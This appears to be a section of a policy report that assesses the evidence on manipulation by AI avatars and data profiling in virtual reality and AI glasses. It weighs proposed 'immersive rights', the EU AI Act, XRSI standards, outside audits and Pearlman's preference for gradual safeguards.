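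The evidence that immersion changes opinions is at most suggestive. *Can Virtual Reality Change Minds?* describes focus groups that watched news about refugees either in virtual reality or as an ordinary video. Several people in the virtual reality groups said they had become more sympathetic, and nobody in the video groups reported a comparable change. But people are poor judges of what changed their minds, and the video groups had already seen similar material.

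For *Mind Games! Exploring the Impact of Dark Patterns in Mixed Reality Scenarios* (2025), researchers made 12 videos of manipulative designs as they would appear to someone walking through a city in mixed-reality glasses. In one, the software sneaked products into a shopping cart. All the designs made viewers less comfortable and less willing to use the technology. This gives companies a commercial reason to avoid manipulation, but only the kind that customers notice. The researchers did not measure whether any of the designs would have worked.

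### Faces, voices and live impersonation

The white paper supports its warning about lifelike avatars with a 2022 study by Sophie Nightingale of Lancaster University and Hany Farid of the University of California, Berkeley. They asked 315 people to sort portraits into real and AI-made faces. The participants were right 48% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. A second group, with some training and feedback, was right 59% of the time. A third group rated the AI-made faces as slightly more trustworthy than the real ones, at 4.82 against 4.48 on a seven-point scale.

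The study showed that AI could make a convincing photograph in 2022. A convincing avatar is much harder to make, because it also has to move, speak and respond without an awkward pause. *Is it Me?* (Zhang, Villa and El Ali, 2026) presents a virtual reality prototype that rewrites what a user says and speaks the new version in a clone of the user's voice. The prototype took 11.6 seconds to respond, including 7.5 seconds to produce the speech. A fraudster who paused that long would arouse suspicion. The technology is not always this slow, however. Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn used a commercial service that let their characters hold spoken conversations in real time.

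Rosenberg's idea that an avatar could borrow some of the customer's own features also has some experimental support. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Manipulative and Deceptive Design* describes a study by Jeremy Bailenson, one of the researchers who coined "mis-experience". He found that people were more likely to vote for a political candidate whose face he had subtly edited to resemble their own. The technique requires only a photograph of the target. The effect might not survive a conversation, in which the avatar could say something foolish or pushy.

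### Recognising people by how they move

The warnings about profiling have firmer support, at least where they concern identifying people. In 2023 Vivek Nair and colleagues studied recordings from more than 55,000 players of *Beat Saber*, a virtual reality game in which players slice blocks in time to music. They trained software on about five minutes of head and hand movement from each person. The software could pick the right player out of the whole group 94% of the time from 100 seconds of new movement, and 73% of the time from 10 seconds.

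So removing a name from headset data does not make the data anonymous. But everyone was playing the same energetic game, and people strolling through a virtual shop may move in less distinctive ways. The software also already had a labelled sample from each player. Nor is the result evidence that software can work out someone's mood or personality, which is a different task from recognising them.

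Nair and colleagues later developed a defence called deep motion masking, which alters movement data so that an avatar still moves naturally but is harder to link to its owner. This kind of filter can protect users from one another and from app developers, but it offers less protection from the headset maker, which can read the sensor data before the filter alters it.

### How many people are exposed?

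Horizon Worlds fell far short of its 2022 target of 500,000 users. Wallace and Rosenberg called that a daily target, but The Wall Street Journal, which reported on Meta's internal documents in October 2022, gave it as a monthly target and put actual users at fewer than 200,000. Brown and colleagues also gave a monthly count of about 200,000. They put 2022 headset sales at just under 9 million and noted that many owners used their headsets for games and stories with no other live person in them. Few people, then, could have met a disguised salesperson in a virtual world. These figures are more than three years old and can't show how many people use virtual worlds or AI glasses in 2026.

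Low use of immersive technology reduces the total harm, but not the harm to each person who uses it. It also weakens the white paper's claim about mass manipulation, because a propagandist who wants to reach millions of voters has little reason to build a virtual crowd that hardly anyone will see.

The warnings could apply to more people with glasses, which can be worn all day and don't require visiting a virtual world. But only some of the evidence applies to glasses. Wei and colleagues relied on pupil and heart-rate sensors in a headset, and a light frame with a camera, microphones and speakers has neither. Its assistant can still give spoken advice throughout the day. The closest test of that is the eight-week chatbot experiment, in which covert persuasion barely worked. Glasses would become more worrying if their assistants started raising subjects themselves, a direction Meta described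 in its 2026 keynote when it promised "proactive" companions.

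## What rules and standards do they propose, and would they work?

In their 2023 white paper, Pearlman, Wallace and Rosenberg ask governments to guarantee four "immersive rights": experiential authenticity, emotional privacy, behavioural privacy and human agency. The ideas are largely Rosenberg's. The rules for the first three rights are all based on the same three papers, which he published in 2022, and the right to human agency is meant to address the AI Manipulation Problem. Pearlman put her name to all four rights, but in her own words she describes more gradual safeguards.

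### The four immersive rights

Experiential authenticity means being able to tell a chance encounter from a paid one. Platforms would have to make every promotional object and every "virtual spokesperson" look and sound distinct. The avatar selling backpacks might need a coloured outline and an unusual voice. There is a small precedent from Pearlman's time at Linden Lab. She told Tony that its software checked links posted in chat and showed the validated ones in a different colour.

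A platform can easily label an advertiser that pays it, but it would have more trouble labeling a manufacturer that opened ordinary user accounts and sent in its own avatars. Labels may also achieve less than the white paper assumes, since telling people that an AI would try to persuade them did not detectably weaken the AI's effect in the conspiracy-theory experiment. A label would at least stop an avatar from passing as another shopper.

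Several of the proposed rules protect emotional privacy. Software would not be allowed to use vital signs, or facial expressions too brief for people to notice, to detect emotions. Regulators should consider banning emotional profiling, which means recording how someone reacts over time to predict later reactions. They should also ban or strictly regulate real-time emotional analysis when its purpose is to persuade.

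The rule on vital signs would stop the backpack avatar from using the customer's pulse, but only the rule on persuasion covers how it responds to her smile or slow reply. The underlying principle, that software should not read people better than another person could, is also hard to enforce. People differ a lot in how well they read faces, and a video of a smile also records the fleeting expressions around it, so an inspector would have to find out what the software did with the video.

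The proposal for behavioural privacy is based on the fact that a headset needs its wearer's movements and gaze only while it is drawing the scene. The white paper therefore suggests banning platforms from storing this data over time and restricting them from linking it to data about emotions. This proposal has the clearest technical support of the four. The software that recognised *Beat Saber* players had to learn from recordings of each person, and a platform that kept no recordings could not build up enough to train it.

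But moderators may need recordings as evidence. If a user complains that another avatar followed her around and made obscene gestures, a moderator needs to see how both avatars moved. The white paper itself recommends reporting tools and content moderation. A platform could keep the last few minutes of recordings and delete them unless someone complained, but the proposed rule has no such exception. The rule could also allow a platform to delete the raw data but keep a conclusion drawn from it, such as "responds to stories about shoddy goods". To prevent that, it would have to cover inferred data explicitly.

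The right to human agency deals with the feedback loop itself. Governments would ban or tightly restrict any AI system that "closes the loop" around a user in real time to persuade, coerce or manipulate. An advantage of this rule is that it applies to any sensor, so a company could not escape it by switching from tracking pupils to analyzing tone of voice. But it treats persuasion like coercion, so it would also cover a chatbot that talks someone out of a conspiracy theory by answering each objection in turn, which few people would want to ban.

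### Tutors and therapists

A tutoring avatar that detects a pupil's frown and offers an easier problem would run the same kind of loop as the backpack avatar. So would a therapy avatar that monitors the heart rate of a patient who is afraid of heights and lowers a virtual balcony when the fear rises too fast. The tutor is plausible, since iLRN (2026), a network for research on immersive learning, says AI is rapidly entering immersive classrooms as adaptive tutors, virtual facilitators and behaviour monitors.

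The tutor could respond to a visible frown under the white paper's rules. But if regulators banned emotional profiling "of all kinds", the tutor could not store the fact that fractions upset this pupil for use the next week. The therapy avatar would break the rule on vital signs, because that rule has no medical exception. It might also break the rule on loops, because coaxing a patient one step closer to the railing is persuasion.

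These cases differ from the shop because the patient knows that the system is reading her pulse, has agreed to it, and wants the result it is designed to produce. At XRSI's December 2023 roundtable on regulation, Elsa Papadopoulou of the European Research Executive Agency urged regulators to ask, "For what purpose will the AI tool be used?" A rule based on purpose could allow the therapist but ban the disguised salesperson.

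But a company can use the same emotional data for more than one purpose. A tutoring company also wants families to renew their subscriptions, and it can use software that detects when a child feels proud to choose when to suggest the next course. Consent to tutoring should not count as consent to this kind of selling. A workable version of the right would probably let the company use emotional readings for teaching but not for sales.

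### How the EU's AI Act treats the same cases

The AI Act, which the European Union adopted in 2024, divides these cases differently. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. A school would therefore probably break the law by using a tutor that inferred frustration from pupils' faces, while a clinic could use the therapy avatar. The ban does not protect customers in shops.

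The Act also bans AI that uses subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if they seriously impair someone's ability to make an informed decision and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. The ban could cover an avatar that talks a person out of their savings, but probably not one that sells someone a $140 backpack, even if it made up every story it told.

The Act's transparency rules cover part of this gap. Companies must tell people that they are dealing with an AI, unless that is obvious, and must tell them when a system is reading their emotions. The company could not pass the avatar off as a fellow shopper, but after making both disclosures, it could still have the avatar adjust its sales pitch to her facial expressions.

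The immersive rights would go further because they don't require proof of significant harm. This is their main advantage, since the loss from each sale may be tiny and a regulator would struggle to show that the loop caused it. But it also means they need exceptions more than the Act's narrower bans do.

### Standards that companies can choose to follow

Standards Australia is not a government body and cannot ban anything. The white paper supports standards because laws take time. It cites the Collingridge dilemma, which holds that people can't predict a technology's effects until it is widely used, and by then it is difficult and expensive to change. A standard could give developers something to follow until there are laws.

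XRSI had already written a framework, *The XR Privacy Framework* (2020). Its contributors included a lawyer, an adviser on EU data protection, a child safety adviser and a game designer who worked on location privacy. Many of them also held posts or advisory roles at XRSI, so the group was more varied in expertise than in affiliation. The entry *Framework* in XRSI's list of definitions describes a framework as a set of rules and guidelines "whether or not having the force of law". XRSI's privacy framework doesn't have that force, so a company has to follow it only if a law or a contract requires it to.

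The newer Responsible Data Governance (RDG) standard applies beyond XR. XRSI launched version 2025v1 on 12 June 2025 to help organisations reduce "data exposure risks". The Metaverse Standards Forum also hosted an online session introducing the standard and made the slides and a recording available.

Pearlman and Rosenberg fear manipulation as well as data exposure. A company could encrypt its customers' gaze data, share it with nobody, and still use it to time a sales pitch. RDG would do little about the AI Manipulation Problem unless its requirements also limited how companies use data internally. XRSI's launch summary does not list the requirements, explain how compliance is assessed, or name organisations that have adopted the standard, so customers cannot judge from it what an RDG label guarantees.

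Independent assessors would also make XRSI's certificates more credible. According to Interledger Community, Pearlman builds "global standards and certifications" as head of XRSI and Cautelare. In Metaverse Safety Week's *Global Policy and Regulations* (2023), XRSI lists writing standards, certification and professional advice among its services. An organisation that does all three for the same company would be judging the results of its own advice. XRSI is a nonprofit with no shareholders, but it still depends on outside funding.

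Pam Dixon, who founded the World Privacy Forum, warned the roundtable about AI evaluation tools more broadly. Her organisation had surveyed those used by governments and international bodies, and found that they too often lacked meaningful oversight and quality checks. A poor tool can do harm by giving people false confidence, and a certificate for a headset could do the same.

### Outside audits and trade secrets

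Franklin Graves of HCA Healthcare told the roundtable that companies often use trade secret claims to block access to important data. His session recommended that independent auditors test AI systems, and that companies disclose selected information to meet regulatory requirements while protecting sensitive intellectual property. It also proposed discussing public-interest exceptions to trade secret law, with the EU's approach as a possible model.

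Audits look like the most useful of these ideas for the AI Manipulation Problem, because an auditor might not need the company's code. Two testers could give the backpack avatar the same answers, one smiling and the other frowning. If the avatar reliably changes its sales pitch over many visits, it is probably using their faces. With the company's cooperation, auditors could also feed the system made-up pulse readings, a control that Wei and colleagues' headset experiment lacked. Each user sees a different scene, and such tests would help reveal differences that an ordinary inspector could miss. But a company might detect the testers and behave better in front of them, so auditors would need to make some visits unannounced.

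Selective disclosure depends more on trust. The roundtable report praises Meta for withholding a Project Aria dataset to study how people might misuse it, then releasing it with guidelines for responsible use. The delay may well have been sensible, but Meta decided when to withhold and release the data, and a company could give the same reason for hiding something embarrassing.

### What the Swarm AI votes can show

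The organisers also questioned the participants using Swarm AI, the tool from Rosenberg's company. The group rated transparency "critical" for trust in the metaverse market (88% "conviction"), rated current regulatory frameworks "ineffective" (79%), and wanted independent regulators to lead the development of rules (75%). It put the chance of international collaboration on regulatory standards within five years at only 20–40%.

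Metaverse Safety Week does not give the number of voters or explain how the tool calculates conviction. The report attributes the verdict on current rules to converging "expert opinions", but Pearlman had told Tony that anyone attending could answer, including observers. Rosenberg had also opened the event with a talk about AI manipulation. The votes are best read as a straw poll of people who chose to attend a safety event, so they can't show that experts in general agree. The verdict of "ineffective" also doesn't specify which laws fail or how.

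### Pearlman's preference for gradual safeguards

Pearlman told Tony that developers should not start by imposing 60 controls on a new platform. She pointed out that someone who has to stay inside a protective bubble can't connect with anybody. A closed community of 40 people can mostly moderate itself. Once a platform has more than a thousand people and five incidents of harassment a day, developers may need to remove offenders or let users mute others. She also wanted the controls to suit the use, since a social world and a surgical training program carry different risks.

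Pearlman wants companies to consult people with different expertise and backgrounds when they decide when to add a safeguard, which she calls keeping "human intelligence in the loop". She had a personal reason to distrust decisions that companies make through their terms of service alone. As a convert to Islam, she could be in danger in some countries if a platform exposed her identity. But she accepted that complete anonymity makes users harder to protect, because safety staff can't see what anyone is doing.

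This approach is practical for small developers, who can't afford every control on the first day. It works much better for harassment than for manipulation. People who are harassed usually know it and can complain, so a company can use the number of incidents to decide when to act. People who buy a backpack from a disguised avatar don't know there is anything to report. An AI can also manipulate each person in a community of 40 as easily as in a community of a million, so waiting for a platform to grow before adding controls leaves people in small communities unprotected.

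Her proposal that AI should stop glasses from recording in bedrooms and bathrooms has a different problem, because the glasses must capture an image of a room to recognise it. The wearer loses little privacy if the image is processed on the device and then discarded, but sending it to a company's servers would expose the room the limit was meant to keep private. Pearlman also described the limits as the wearer's preferences, like her own wish not to record her kitchen. A visitor's glasses would need to follow the host's preferences instead, and she did not explain how they would obtain them.

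She wanted redress she could trust as she trusts American Express. That trust rests on more than the company's goodwill, because US federal law limits what cardholders can lose to unauthorised charges, and their statements let them spot such charges. An immersive platform could similarly provide a log of every sponsored encounter, showing who paid and what the avatar said. The log would not have to store the user's pulse or gaze, so it need not conflict with behavioural privacy.

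### Can she oppose bans and also propose them?

The white paper Pearlman co-wrote recommends bans, or at least that governments consider them, for each of the last three rights. Yet seven months after it appeared, she told Tony that people didn't have to say "No technology, ban the technology", and she presented XRSI as different from groups that simply tell developers not to do things.

Most of the conflict disappears if she opposes banning technologies but accepts banning particular uses of them. The white paper would not outlaw headsets, avatars or AI, and several of its rules offer strict regulation as an alternative to a ban. In the same interview she also wanted children protected before harm occurred, which is hard to do by waiting for incidents.

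Some of the conflict remains. A general rule against using vital signs to detect emotions would apply whatever the purpose, to the therapy avatar as well as the salesperson. She told Tony she wanted to avoid this kind of broad restriction. She prefers to fit safeguards to their context, which suggests a narrower rule against using such signals to sell or campaign. That rule would be easier to reconcile with both of her positions.

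### Who gets to decide?

Rob Sherman of Meta argued at the roundtable that AI glasses could translate speech and improve accessibility. He also wanted academics, nonprofits and companies to help shape the rules. "We need to make these hard decisions together collaboratively," he said. His argument has some merit, because a regulator that never heard from blind users might restrict the cameras they rely on, and engineers know which sensor readings a device needs.

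Pearlman uses almost the same language, but she told Tony about a case in which Meta had decided alone. When the company made headset owners log in with a company-wide identity, she privately told Nick Clegg, then a senior Meta executive, that this was unacceptable. When one of Meta's privacy staff replied that they had to find a balance, she answered, "We have to find the balance together."

Consultation would not settle such a dispute, because Meta could listen to every objection and still keep the requirement. The roundtable's participants also noted that smaller countries struggle to influence global technology rules, which mostly reflect Western interests. Shared decision-making would need a way for outsiders to overrule a company, such as a regulator that could block a feature. In the remarks XRSI reported, Sherman did not propose giving outsiders that power.
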